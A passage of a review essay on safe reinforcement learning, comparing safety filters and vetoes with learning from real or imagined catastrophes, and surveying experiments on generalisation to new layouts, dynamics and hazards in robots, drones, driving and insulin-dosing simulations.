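Designers can also train the task policy first and the filter second. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) freezes a robot hand's finished task policy, then spends about four hours training a filter that changes the policy's actions as little as possible. The policy never adapts to the filter, a weakness it shares with the touchdown robots that received their filter late.

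### When the filter is wrong

The theorem assumes a perfect filter, but the learned filters in these experiments were imperfect. The best touchdown robot broke a safety rule in 10% of its simulated games, even with its filter on. On the driving tasks, a filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety failed to prevent some collisions. Even a perfect filter prevents only the catastrophes that its designers specified. For example, the warehouse robot's filter might stop every fall but still let the robot drive into a deep puddle.

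Defenders can reply that an agent's own caution would have gaps too, and that a filter is easier to correct. Mohnot and colleagues point out that a policy that has internalised safety generally needs retraining when a new constraint appears, while a filter can enforce constraints that were absent from training. If builders open a new stairwell, an engineer can add it to the filter's map the same day. Engineers could also test one filter thoroughly and reuse it for many agents, since in *FAITH* a new policy trained through an already finished filter performed about as well as the original policy and filter. This reply is persuasive for hazards that somebody has noticed, but engineers can't correct the filter for a hazard like the puddle until somebody thinks of it.

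The theorem also doesn't cover states from which no action is safe, which an agent can enter by accident. *FAITH* trains its filter to choose the action with the least predicted harm in those states. When the researchers pushed the simulated humanoid towards a protected area, it stayed out in 85% of runs with the filter and 22% without one. After a hard push, the filtered robot gave up its balance and fell away from the area. In the runs where every tested method failed, it intruded about 40% less deeply than the unfiltered robot. So a filter can reduce harm even in states the theorem doesn't cover, though it didn't always prevent it here.

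### Agents that lean on the filter

An agent that never experiences the bad consequences of its unsafe proposals may make more of them. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to test this and other effects of filters. They found that agents sometimes come to depend on the filter, and that whether they do depends partly on the random numbers used in training. In one set of spacecraft-docking runs, agents trained with a filter but no penalties docked successfully 92% of the time with the filter and 34% without it. On a simple pendulum task, agents trained the same way did equally well with or without the filter. The shielded Snake agents also seemed to depend on their filter, since they crashed more than an unshielded agent once they played without it.

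Defenders of a permanent filter can answer that only executed actions do harm, and that some agents come to need fewer corrections. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter made large corrections to a drifting car's steering early in training and few later.

But agents have a reason to avoid corrections only when corrections reduce their reward. In touchdown, an interruption can make a robot lose the game, so it benefits from learning moves the filter allows. At the stairwell, the robot loses no reward by proposing "forward" forever, so a designer who wants fewer unsafe proposals has to penalise them.

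### The agent as a backup

If a filter fails now and then, the number of accidents depends on how often the agent proposes dangerous actions. If the filter misses one dangerous proposal in 10,000, a robot that makes 100 such proposals a day will fall about once every 100 days, while a robot that makes one a day will fall about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. The two robots are equally good under the theorem, because it assumes the filter never misses.

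Defenders can accept this and add a correction penalty, which may barely reduce performance. In the quadrotor experiment, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 reduced the return with the filter on by less than 2%, while the return with it off rose from 31 to 211. Even so, every agent broke the limits at least sometimes with the filter off. Hamilton and colleagues found that penalties made dependence on the filter less likely but did not always prevent it. In the docking runs where unpenalised agents fell from 92% to 34%, penalised agents fell from 73% to 46%.

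This kind of backup works best against random failures, such as a sensor that drops out for a moment. The filter has penalised the robot at the stairwell many times, so the robot will probably keep away while the sensor is out. The backup doesn't help with hazards that the filter's designers left out, because the penalties come from the same filter. If they left out puddles, the filter has never penalised the robot for approaching one, so the robot will drive in whether the filter is on or off.

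## Tests in settings the agent has not met

A robot that stays out of the stairwell with its filter off may have learned only to avoid that spot. To find out, a tester has to change the layout, the dynamics (what each action leads to), the task or the kind of hazard. About a dozen experiments have done this, mostly by changing the layout or the dynamics. One changed the task, and none introduced a new kind of hazard. Most are also weak evidence about vetoes, because the agents learned from harm in a simulator or kept their filters on during the test. One experiment did compare agents penalized for vetoed actions with agents that collided during training, and the agents that had collided did better on unseen layouts.

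### Lava in a new place

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) ran a simple test on new layouts in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. Their agent moves through a 5-by-5 grid with walls, one green goal and one red square of lava. It earns +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping into the lava, and 0 if it does neither within 50 steps. No filter blocked its actions during training, so it learned about lava by stepping into it. It then faced new grids with the same colours and rules, and could not learn any further.

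The standard agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Even after training on 1,000 different grids, it still sometimes walked into lava on new ones. Agents could also perform perfectly on their training grids and fail dangerously on others. Lava should be an easy hazard to learn because it always looks the same and does its harm immediately, and the agent had a million training episodes. So experiencing the consequences of a hazard doesn't by itself teach an agent to avoid it in a new place.

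The network's design may be part of the difficulty. It received each picture as one long list of pixel values, so nothing built into it linked lava in the top row to lava in the bottom row. More variety in training helps with this. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents generalised perfectly across similar grids after training on 10,000 of them. *MetaDrive* (2021), which introduced a driving simulator of the same name, also found that agents trained on more scenarios crashed less in new ones.

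Two additions made catastrophes in the grids much rarer. One was an ensemble, which averaged the action values of nine DQNs trained from different random starting points. In one example, a single network rated the move into the lava highest, but the average of the nine did not. The other was a blocker, trained on a record of which moves had ended in lava. During the test, it rejected any move it classified as catastrophic and went on to the agent's next-best move.

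With more than 100 training grids, the blocked agent reached the goal on fewer new grids than the plain DQN, possibly because the blocker stopped some safe actions. The blocker learned from recorded catastrophes rather than from a person's vetoes, so every agent in this study had experienced the harm.

The new grids came from the same random process as the training grids. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a harder test, in which agents train with obstacles near the centre and then face obstacles near the edge. This would expose an agent that had learned to avoid the centre rather than the obstacles themselves, although a filter stays on during the test.

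### When the harm comes several steps later

In the grid, the harm comes one step after the mistake. Kenton and colleagues also tried CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels, in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. They removed every obstacle except lava. A jump can last about five steps, according to a summary by their research group, OATML, and the agent can't change where it lands once it is in the air.

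The researchers trained five agents on each set of 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. On new levels, combining the five by averaging or by majority vote barely reduced catastrophes compared with using a single agent. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the delay is the cause. OATML adds that an ensemble can make successive actions inconsistent. For example, the vote might favour a run-up on one step and a halt on the next, and the shortened run-up may not carry the agent across the gap.

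The rewards suggest another explanation. In CoinRun, an agent lost 5 points for falling into lava, but also for running out of time. An agent unsure whether it could clear a gap therefore had little to gain by waiting at the edge, whereas a jump might lead to the coin. In the grid, running out of time carried no penalty. The two experiments differ in their rewards as well as the delay, so CoinRun doesn't show how much the delay alone matters.

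A delay between an action and its harm is also a problem for a blocker that learns from recorded catastrophes. Such a blocker learns to block the last action before the harm, but in CoinRun the agent is by then in mid-air and will land in lava whatever it does. The blocker would therefore intervene when no safe action was left. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they did not test a blocker in CoinRun.

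Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, illustrate the problem with a chain of states. Once the agent enters the chain, both of its actions in each state lead to the next, until it reaches the harm at the end. Blocking the last move achieves nothing because the mistake was to enter the chain. To find that mistake, someone has to work backwards from the harm, in a simulator or as accident investigators do after a plane crash. A shield with an accurate model finds such mistakes in advance.

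For delayed hazards, a veto could be more informative than a catastrophe. If an overseer vetoes the jump at take-off, the agent learns which action was wrong, whereas if it falls into the lava five steps later, it has to work out which of its recent actions caused the fall. But an early warning can be hard to interpret, as with the Snake penalties for corridors that still looked empty. An early veto is probably most useful when the agent can already observe what makes the action dangerous, such as the width of the gap. None of these experiments compared vetoes and catastrophes on the same delayed hazard.

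Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the CoinRun agents could call for help in time. They treated a low average among the five agents' estimates of future reward, or strong disagreement between them, as a warning. For agents trained on ten levels, disagreement improved the prediction of a catastrophe one step ahead. Predictions ten steps ahead were much less accurate, so the warnings were most reliable when it was already too late to cancel the jump.

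### A comparison of vetoes and collisions

In *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) gave agents with different kinds of experience the same test. A simulated drone had to cross a 10-by-10-metre area scattered with walls and buckets. The researchers generated 100 layouts, used 90 for training and held out 10 for testing.

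Some agents learned by colliding. Others trained under a simulated expert that took control when the drone was in danger, and received a penalty for each step under its control. The expert prevented about 95% of collisions, and the researchers threw away the episodes in which it failed, so these agents learned from no collisions at all. One version learned only from the penalty, while another also learned to copy the expert's replacement actions. For comparison, two further agents learned purely by imitation. With the expert switched off, the collision rates on the 10 new layouts were:

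| What the agent learned from | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Penalties for interventions | 42% |
| Recordings of the expert's own flights | 40% |
| The expert's corrections to the agent's flights (DAgger) | 24% |
| Its own collisions | 22.5% |
| Penalties for interventions, and copying the replacement actions | 0% |

The agents that learned only from penalties collided almost twice as often as those that learned from collisions. These collision rates are averages over the last five evaluations on 10 layouts, so they are rough, but the gap is large.

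Wang and colleagues give results only for the new layouts. The penalty-only agent might have crashed just as often on familiar ones, so its crashes may not show a failure to generalise. It performed acceptably on the new layouts while the expert was there to help, which suggests that it depended on the expert.

The penalties also differed greatly in size. A drone flying towards the goal at the ideal speed earned 7 points per step, and an intervention subtracted 5, so the agent could still earn up to 2 points per step under the expert's control. A collision subtracted 25 points and ended the flight, so the agent also lost any later rewards. The agents that collided therefore had a much stronger incentive to avoid obstacles.

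In the point-robot experiment of Yang and colleagues, the imbalance was reversed. Crashes carried a smaller penalty than unsafe proposals, and the agents penalised for unsafe proposals did better. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but in both, the agents with the larger penalty were safer. The results may therefore reflect the size of the penalty more than whether it came from a veto or a collision.

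The penalty-only method skipped the agent's policy update whenever the expert had control. The agent could learn to avoid situations that triggered interventions, but it got no direct training in what to do once it was in one, and it had to handle those situations itself when the expert was gone. Copying the expert's replacement actions taught the agent how to steer away. The copying agent also kept a greater distance from obstacles than the agent that had learned by colliding.

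This result shows that an agent can pass a test in a new layout without experiencing the harm. But a replacement action gives the agent more information than a veto, because it shows what to do instead. It still doesn't show what the blocked action would have caused. A drone could copy a wide turn around every wall without being able to predict a crash.

### Driving tests on unseen roads

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) similarly combines interventions and demonstrations to train driving agents in MetaDrive. A guardian, which is a competent driving program, takes over when it considers the agent's action very unlikely to be right. The method limits how often the agent may trigger a takeover. It also lowers the estimated value of the agent's actions in those situations and raises the value of the guardian's. Peng and colleagues report that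 the trained agents were safer in tests than agents trained with other methods and generalised well to unseen roads.

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) similarly compares agents that learned from human takeovers with agents trained by standard safe-learning algorithms, testing both without human help in separate environments. In both studies, the supervisor also demonstrates good driving, so neither isolates the effect of a veto.

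Demonstrations can also teach too much caution. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) found that agents trained on human takeovers drove slowly and often gave way at junctions, because people usually slowed the car to rescue it. Such an agent may crash less on any road without being better at recognising danger. Including harmless situations that resemble dangerous ones, such as an empty junction, in a test would help to distinguish general caution from the ability to recognise danger.

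Claims that a test road is new to the agents need checking. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) describes tests on MetaDrive scenarios 10,000 to 10,019, which were meant to be new. But the simulator divides each scenario number by the size of its scenario pool and uses the remainder. With the default pool of 100, the tests ran on scenarios 0 to 19, which were part of the training set. The researchers enlarged the pool to 10,000 and treated the problem as solved, but dividing 10,000 by 10,000 also leaves a remainder of 0, so the test scenarios were still numbered 0 to 19.

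*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) notes that the test scenarios are part of the training pool. Nobody recorded which scenarios the agents had met, so the overlap is unknown. The paper also found that two groups of agents trained with identical settings differed by 11.5 percentage points in catastrophe rate, so a smaller difference between two training methods could easily be due to chance.

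### The same hazard under new dynamics

A warehouse robot takes longer to brake when it carries a heavier load. Even if it has learned to avoid every drop in the building, it could still slide over an edge because it misjudges where it will stop. Tests with new dynamics therefore measure something different from tests with new layouts.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) studied this with simulated diabetes patients. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Patients differ in traits the agent can't observe, such as insulin sensitivity. For each age group and type of diabetes, the researchers trained agents on one patient and tested them on nine others without further learning. They used eight algorithms that learn from a cost signal and try to keep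 the total cost below a limit.

The targets were to spend more than 80% of the time in the healthy range and to score below 5 on an index of clinical risk. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average for the training patients, but none did for the unseen patients. Time in range fell by between 8 and 13 percentage points for those seven. For example, it fell from 87.3% to 76.7% with CPO and from 85.3% to 75.2% with PPO-Lag. The eighth algorithm performed badly on both groups.

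Training on one patient makes this a hard test, because the agent has no chance to learn that patients differ. The agents could also have failed even if they had learned what was dangerous, because low glucose is just as harmful for the new patients but a different dose causes it.

The researchers then added a filter at test time. It predicts how a patient's glucose would change after each of the agent's likeliest actions, and makes actions with dangerous predictions much less probable. The predictor adjusts to each patient using recent readings. This table gives the percentage of time in range for the two algorithms:

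| Patients | CPO, filter off | CPO, filter on | PPO-Lag, filter off | PPO-Lag, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 80.8 | 85.5 | 77.5 | 85.6 |
| Type 2 with insulin pump | 81.5 | 95.1 | 78.8 | 93.0 |
| Type 2 without pump | 74.9 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 81.8 |

Of the 24 combinations of eight algorithms and three patient groups, 2 met both targets without the filter and 14 met them with it. The filter could do little for the worst algorithm because it mostly chose among actions that the agent already favoured. Kwon and colleagues warn that events such as unannounced meals could make the filter's predictions wrong.

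A simpler filter with fixed rules often made things worse. It gave large insulin doses for high glucose, which pushed glucose too low. It then recommended food, which pushed glucose up again. So a filter also has to work under new dynamics. All the agents had learned from costs rather than vetoes, so the study shows what a filter can add at test time but not what an agent learns from being blocked.

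### Filters that adjust to change

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that estimates the current dynamics while the robot moves. Simulated robots reached goals, pressed buttons, pushed objects and drove in circles, in runs that differed in gravity, friction, mass and other hidden properties. These properties ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training. The test used more extreme values, from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, and more obstacles.

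The filter predicts where each candidate action would take the robot and adds a safety margin based on its recent prediction errors. If a floor becomes slippery and the predictions get worse, the margin grows. The full method combines this filter with a training objective that discourages actions with high long-run penalties. Under the new dynamics, the combination balanced safety and task performance more consistently than either part alone. It also compared well with standard algorithms that were given the true values of the hidden properties.

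The two additions did not always reduce violations. In a separate analysis of the settings, an agent with neither addition broke the safety rule in 1.69% of steps on one button task. With both, the rate ranged from 1.58% to 2.43%, depending on how many candidate actions the filter evaluated. The filter stayed on during the main test, so its results don't show how the agents would behave without it.

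*Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) tests a sudden change in dynamics. A robot crosses a 10 by 10 grid with 16 holes, protected by a shield that predicts its next position. After 350 episodes the floor becomes slippery, and every move carries the robot one square further. The shield still predicts moves of one square, so it allows some moves that end in a hole until it has retrained its model.

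The remedy, also called Fear Field, widens the forbidden area around each hole by the size of the prediction error. Suppose a hole lies two squares to the robot's right. The outdated model predicts that a move right will end beside the hole, so the ordinary shield allows it and the robot slides into the hole. The prediction is off by one square, so Fear Field also forbids the square beside the hole. The shield then blocks the move even though the model's prediction is still wrong.

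Over the whole experiment, the rate of unsafe states was 0.77% for an agent without a shield, 0.0156% with the ordinary shield and 0.0018% with Fear Field. The first figure includes many falls from early training, so it overstates the effect of the slippery floor. But the unshielded agent did fall into holes again just after the change, even though it had learned from real falls. It had stored a value for each move from each square, and those values were out of date once the same move led somewhere else. The shielded agents kept their shields on, so this experiment can't show which kind of training better prepared an agent for the change.

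### Carrying a record of harm to other tasks and agents

Shperberg and colleagues propose a shield that records each catastrophic action in a table, along with the state in which the agent took it, and blocks that combination from then on. They tested it in a grid where lava sometimes covers some of the squares. The agent lost 1,000 points for stepping into lava and earned 10 for reaching the goal.

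In one experiment, the goal could be in any of three corners. Agents with the table learned to reach all three, after 30,000 steps on average. Agents without it, including some trained with safe-learning algorithms, ended up hardly moving. The table helped with every goal because it records only what is dangerous, not where the agent should go. But the agents practised all three goals during training, so the experiment didn't test them on a new task.

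Ten agents that shared one table found the best policy about ten times faster than ten with separate tables, and made fewer catastrophic mistakes as a group. A warehouse could use the same method to protect all its robots after one falls. But the knowledge is in the filter, and the experiment doesn't show what the agents would do without it.

The table also can't generalise. It would stop every robot at the edge where one had fallen, but not at the next edge. Shperberg and colleagues designed their grid to exclude generalisation, so agents can't see the lava and receive only a code for its current arrangement. Lava on one square might represent a dog in front of a car, and lava on the next square a patch of ice. The researchers suggest adding a classifier that could recognise new mistakes, but they didn't test one.

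### No test with a new kind of hazard

None of these experiments tests the agent on a new kind of hazard. Lava in the grids of Kenton and colleagues is always red, and the unseen diabetes patients have the same glucose limits as the training patients. In Road Runner, the blocker failed to detect an unfamiliar way of dying, but this doesn't show what the agent had learned.

Wang and colleagues came closest to such a test when they moved their drone from simulation to the real world. The simulated obstacles were walls and buckets, and the real ones were triangular and square pillars made of foam board. But they first tuned the policy on 100,000 frames of expert flying and then continued training it among the pillars. A person could also take control during the real-world tests for safety, so the drone was not tested with that protection switched off.

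The researchers could have used their simulator to run a first test with a new hazard, with little extra work. They could have left buckets out of the training layouts, trained one group of drones with an expert vetoing collisions and another with collisions allowed, and then flown both groups among buckets with the expert switched off.

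## Experiments with simulated and imagined catastrophes

An agent behind a filter never finds out what a vetoed action would have led to, but a world model can predict it. The agent generates imagined rollouts, a person or a program marks the ones that contain a catastrophe, and the agent trains on the marked rollouts or uses them to plan. This could teach the agent much more than a veto does, but how much depends on how well the world model predicts events the agent has never caused, and on who or what marks the rollouts.

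### A rollout at the stairwell

Suppose the warehouse robot is 1.2 metres from the edge of the stairwell and rolling towards it at 1 metre per second. Once a second it can hold its speed or brake, and braking immediately cuts its speed by 0.5 metres per second. The world model predicts where the robot will be one second later, then uses that prediction as the starting point for its next prediction.

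| Imagined actions | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, hold | 0.2 m from the edge, at 1 m/s | 0.8 m past the edge | Falls |
| Hold, brake | 0.2 m from the edge, at 1 m/s | 0.3 m past the edge | Falls |
| Brake, brake | 0.7 m from the edge, at 0.5 m/s | 0.7 m from the edge, at rest | Stops safely |

After a veto, the robot has a record that "hold" was blocked and perhaps that it lost a point. The rollouts also show that both sequences beginning with "hold" end in a fall, so the first action was the mistake, even though the robot was still on solid floor a second later. The last row shows an alternative that works. A filter that only checked whether the next move crosses the edge would allow the first "hold" and intervene only at 0.2 metres, when braking no longer helps.

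The robot can also use the model to look for the cause of the fall. It can erase the yellow tape from the imagined scene and run the same actions again, then put the tape back, fill in the hole and run them once more. If the robot still falls without the tape but doesn't fall without the hole, the hole is the cause. But if every drop in the model's data had tape around it, the model may predict solid floor once the tape is erased.

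An agent can use such rollouts in two main ways. It can train on them as if they were real experience, or it can plan by comparing many imagined sequences, carrying out the start of the best one, and planning again from the resulting state. Engineers call the second approach model predictive control.

### Asking people about imagined behavior

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced an algorithm called ReQueST, which works in five steps:

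1. Train a world model on recorded behavior.
2. Generate imagined rollouts that would be informative to label.
3. Ask a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Retrain a set of reward models, which are networks that predict the person's label, on all the labels so far. Return to step 2 until the person is satisfied.
5. Let the agent plan with the world model and the reward models.

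Each label has a fixed reward, which in Reddy and colleagues' navigation task was +1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. If the reward models on average give an imagined state a 20% chance of being good and a 50% chance of being unsafe, the state's predicted reward is (0.2 × 1) + (0.5 × −10) = −4.8.

The second step looks for four kinds of rollout. Some have a high predicted reward, which exposes mistakes that an agent would otherwise exploit. Some have a low predicted reward, which brings up catastrophes that rarely occur in ordinary data. Others are unlike anything labelled so far, or are ones on which the reward models disagree. In each case the algorithm picks the rollout τ that maximises

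J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how well the rollout fits the aim, p is its probability under the world model, and λ sets how much realism matters.

ReQueST can distinguish between rules that fit all the recorded evidence. Suppose one reward model has learned "avoid drops" and another "avoid yellow tape". They agree about the stairwell, so J, measured as disagreement, is 0 there. They disagree completely about tape on flat ground, where J is 0.69. Suppose also that log p is −1 for the stairwell and −5 for the flat tape, which is less likely because the building has none. With λ at 0.1, the flat tape scores 0.19 and the stairwell −0.1, so the person gets a question about the flat tape, and the answer shows which rule is right. With λ at 1, the scores are −4.31 and −1, so the person gets another question about the stairwell. SABRE, the algorithm of Bennett and colleagues, could query only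 states it had observed, whereas ReQueST can generate new ones.

In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in tests. Reddy and colleagues report that ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state and that its agent never entered the trap. For comparison, they trained other reward models on labels for real behavior in the training environment. Agents had hardly ever come near the trap there, so these models had no labels for it, and the agents that used them failed in 75% of tests.

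The researchers made the task easier by programming the agent's movements into the world model instead of having it learn them, and by using a program with access to the right answers to do the labelling. Each imagined rollout was a single jump from the starting point to anywhere on the map. So the experiment shows that asking about imagined states can reveal a danger that the agent's real behavior did not, but it doesn't show that a learned model can simulate the danger correctly. When the agent started in the same place in testing as in training, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods.

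Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, removed most of these simplifications. Their agent had to collect apples on a platform in a 3D world, where it could see only what was in front of it and could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform, producing about 15,000 recordings to train the world model. Contractors then spent another 10 hours watching imagined clips and drawing a curve for each, rating how good or bad each moment was.

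The agent ate two of the three apples on average. Training it, including the contractors' exploration, involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard agent that learned by falling. The contractors' own slips limited this reduction, because the finished agent rarely fell. The standard agent gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each fall. When Rahtz and colleagues raised the penalty to 5 or 10, it failed to learn the task.

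### World models that have never recorded a fall

The most serious objection to imagined catastrophes is that when a filter stops an agent from going over an edge, the world model's training data contains no falls. The model might then predict a fall, more floor, or a blur beyond the edge.

Rahtz and colleagues deleted every recording in which a contractor fell, retrained the world model, and collected new curves for the new model's clips. The agent's safety in tests did not change significantly, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train on safe data.

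The contractors' instructions probably explain much of it. They had to mark a moment as bad when the agent was close to the edge, before any fall. The world model therefore only had to predict the approach, and safe recordings contain plenty of approaches. The contractors supplied the knowledge that edges are dangerous, so the agent could learn to stay away from edges without ever predicting what lies beyond them. By the four standards, it could pass a switch-off test and perhaps a new-layout test while failing to predict the harm.

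Evidence from latent shielding points the other way. In this method, from *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, the shield uses the agent's own world model. Before each action it generates a batch of imagined rollouts, 20 in the grid experiments, and replaces the action if too many of them contain a violation of the safety rule. The agent also receives a penalty for each replacement. The agents moved around grids with unsafe squares for 500 steps per run:

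| Grid | Violations per test run, no shield | Violations per test run, latent shield | Training violations, no shield | Training violations, latent shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same each time | 2.25 | 0.30 | 2,306 | 1,262 |
| Newly generated | 33.7 | 4.50 | 15,309 | 14,018 |

The shield cut violations in tests more than seven-fold on both kinds of grid. But it stayed on during these tests, so they didn't measure how careful the agent itself had become. On the generated grids, the shielded agent still entered unsafe squares about 14,000 times during training, only 8% less often than the unshielded one. The researchers call this a necessary sacrifice, since the world model has to learn what a violation looks like.

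They also trained an agent behind a shield with direct access to the grid's program. This agent never entered an unsafe square, but on the generated grids it earned less than a quarter of the reward. When the researchers used each agent's world model to predict the results of the same ten actions, the agent with latent shielding produced the most accurate pictures. They suggest as one possible explanation that the fully protected agent had difficulty representing unsafe squares because it had never been in one. This is consistent with the objection, but the comparison used only one sequence of pictures. The latent-shielding agent also had extra training in predicting violations, which could explain the difference instead.

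### Where else the falls can come from

A simulator can supply the missing catastrophes. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, let agents practise in varied simulated environments where catastrophes did no harm, then moved them to an unfamiliar one where they did. Their method, CARL, trains several world models at once and scores each plan as

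predicted reward − λ × predicted catastrophes

For each step of the plan, CARL works out the share of models that predict a catastrophe. It adds up these shares, multiplies the total by a penalty weight λ, and subtracts the result from the plan's score. Suppose a route along the edge of the stairwell scores 10 before the penalty and a detour scores 7. If two of five models predict a fall at one step of the edge route, and λ is 20, the edge route's score drops to 10 − 20 × 0.4 = 2 and the robot takes the detour.

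In one task, a car had to turn a corner without touching the edges of the road. The training cars were between 0.05 and 0.1 units wide, and the test cars were up to 0.2. For cars like those in training, CARL did slightly worse than the same kind of model without the catastrophe term. For wider cars it did better, by a margin that grew with width, and at the greatest width it was the only method that completed the turn. The pattern was similar when agents had to balance longer poles than they had practised with, although with the longest poles caution only delayed the fall.

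Every agent in this comparison had practised in similar environments, so the results show that acting cautiously on a model's predictions helps, but not whether experiencing catastrophes does. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without catastrophe labels, which scored each plan by the worse half of its predicted rewards. This general pessimism was a poor substitute for knowing which outcomes were catastrophic. On a simulated running robot with a disabled joint, it earned a reward of about 750, compared with nearly 1,200 without any caution and about 1,400 with the labels.

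Old accident records are another source of examples. Reddy and colleagues suggest adding past failures to the world model's data, and point out that the model can then be used for many later tasks. But these records contain only accidents that happened to occur.

If there are no records of falls, the agent can at least avoid places where its world models disagree. This might keep the robot away from the edge, but it would also keep it off the harmless dark mat, so the robot would have learned to avoid the unfamiliar. This method also fails if all the models make the same mistake. For example, networks trained only on solid floor might all predict that the floor continues.

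Designers can also build what they already know into an agent's world model. The warehouse robot's designers could specify that anything without support falls, so that the robot only has to learn to recognise missing support. This would probably be the most reliable remedy for stairwells, and it would also cover loading docks and lift shafts. It doesn't help when the designers don't know how a hazard works.

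### Judging the imagined states

An agent can predict a fall perfectly without knowing that falling is bad. That judgment comes from a person in ReQueST and from a formal safety rule in latent shielding. In *VLM-SAFE*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and responds in text, to provide it. They trained simulated cars entirely on recorded driving.

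The vision-language model receives a recorded camera image and the car's speed, and gives a safety score from 0 to 1. An empty road is worth 1, a red light 0.3, and a cyclist in the car's lane 0.2. The world model then learns to predict this score along with the next scene, so it can score imagined states by itself. The score controls how strongly the agent learns from reward in each state, by multiplying the update by

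ε + (1 − ε) × safety score

where ε is a small minimum. With ε at 0.1, a state with a score of 0.9 gets a multiplier of 0.91 and a state with a score of 0.2 gets 0.28. The agent therefore learns to pursue reward mainly in safe situations. A separate cost signal, based on measures such as collision risk and leaving the lane, discourages dangerous driving.

Adding the safety score lowered the average cost in all six groups of driving tasks, for example from 21.6 to 18.8 on a four-lane road. The differences were often small compared with the variation between runs. The cars also completed only 1% of routes in the navigation task and 20% on the four-lane road, where a simpler method completed 59%.

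The score is inherently limited as a way of teaching reasons. Qu and colleagues prove that it never changes how actions rank by reward within a state, because it multiplies all their rewards by the same number. It can mark a junction as dangerous but can't show that braking there is better than accelerating. The vision-language model also writes a reason for each score, such as a vehicle braking ahead, but the researchers use this text only for debugging.

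The score also sometimes stayed high when a collision was imminent or had already happened. The recordings came from skilled driving programs that rarely crashed, and many of the crashes were rear-end collisions caused by other cars, which a front camera can't capture. The researchers therefore capped the score at 0.4 whenever the simulator reported extreme risk. On the scale they gave the model, 0.4 is also the score for a yellow light. Like the world model, the judge is least reliable on catastrophes, and its designers have few chances to notice this when they use safe data.

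### How prediction errors become accidents

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey, traces how an error in a world model leads to an unsafe action. Most errors are harmless. If the warehouse robot's model places a distant shelf 10 centimetres too far to the left, the robot still takes the same route. The survey calls an error decision-critical if it changes something the choice of plan depends on, such as which plan looks safest. A model that is very accurate on average can therefore still be dangerous.

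Errors can also grow over a rollout, because each prediction is the starting point for the next. Suppose the robot is 70 centimetres from the edge, moving at 1 metre per second, and carrying a heavy parcel that reduces its braking from 0.5 to 0.4 metres per second each second. The model doesn't account for the parcel and predicts that the robot will stop 20 centimetres before the edge. The robot is actually 10 centimetres further forward than predicted after one second and 30 centimetres further after two, which puts it 10 centimetres past the edge.

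Planning makes this worse because a planner searches for the plan with the best predicted outcome, and some plans look good only because the model is wrong about them. Suppose 100 of the robot's candidate routes lead straight across the stairwell, and the model has an independent 1% chance of predicting solid floor for each one. The chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. These routes are shorter than the detour, so the planner would choose one that looks safe, and the robot would fall.

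Uncertainty estimates should catch such cases, but the survey cites work where they were too unreliable to help. Even estimates that are accurate on average may be wrong for the plans a planner picks, since it picks the ones that look best. Wang and colleagues found few experiments that measure both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the risk of the plans chosen using its predictions.

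Two further errors are especially relevant to agents behind filters. The first is that a world model compresses what it observes and may discard details that don't affect reward. If a filter always stops the robot before the edge, the depth of the drop never affects what the robot experiences, so the model may well discard it. The second is the error from the lava grid, where a model trained on proposed actions predicts that a blocked move is harmless. The survey notes that this can be a legitimate prediction about the agent and its filter together, but it is false about the agent alone.

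Newer systems address parts of this problem. According to the survey, SafeDreamer predicts safety costs separately from rewards, and PIGDreamer (2025) gives the agent extra information during training to help it handle hazards it can only partly observe. The evidence for PIGDreamer comes from simulated control tasks, not deployment.

### A direct comparison with vetoes

Most of these experiments compare imagination with learning from real behavior, or with the same world model used less cautiously. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared imagination with vetoes. One group of agents trained with a version of Saunders and colleagues' scheme, in which a blocker checks the next action and the agent is penalized for each veto. The other group used the same blocker and the same way of finding replacement actions, but imagined up to ten steps ahead and replaced the next action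 if the blocker flagged any of those steps.

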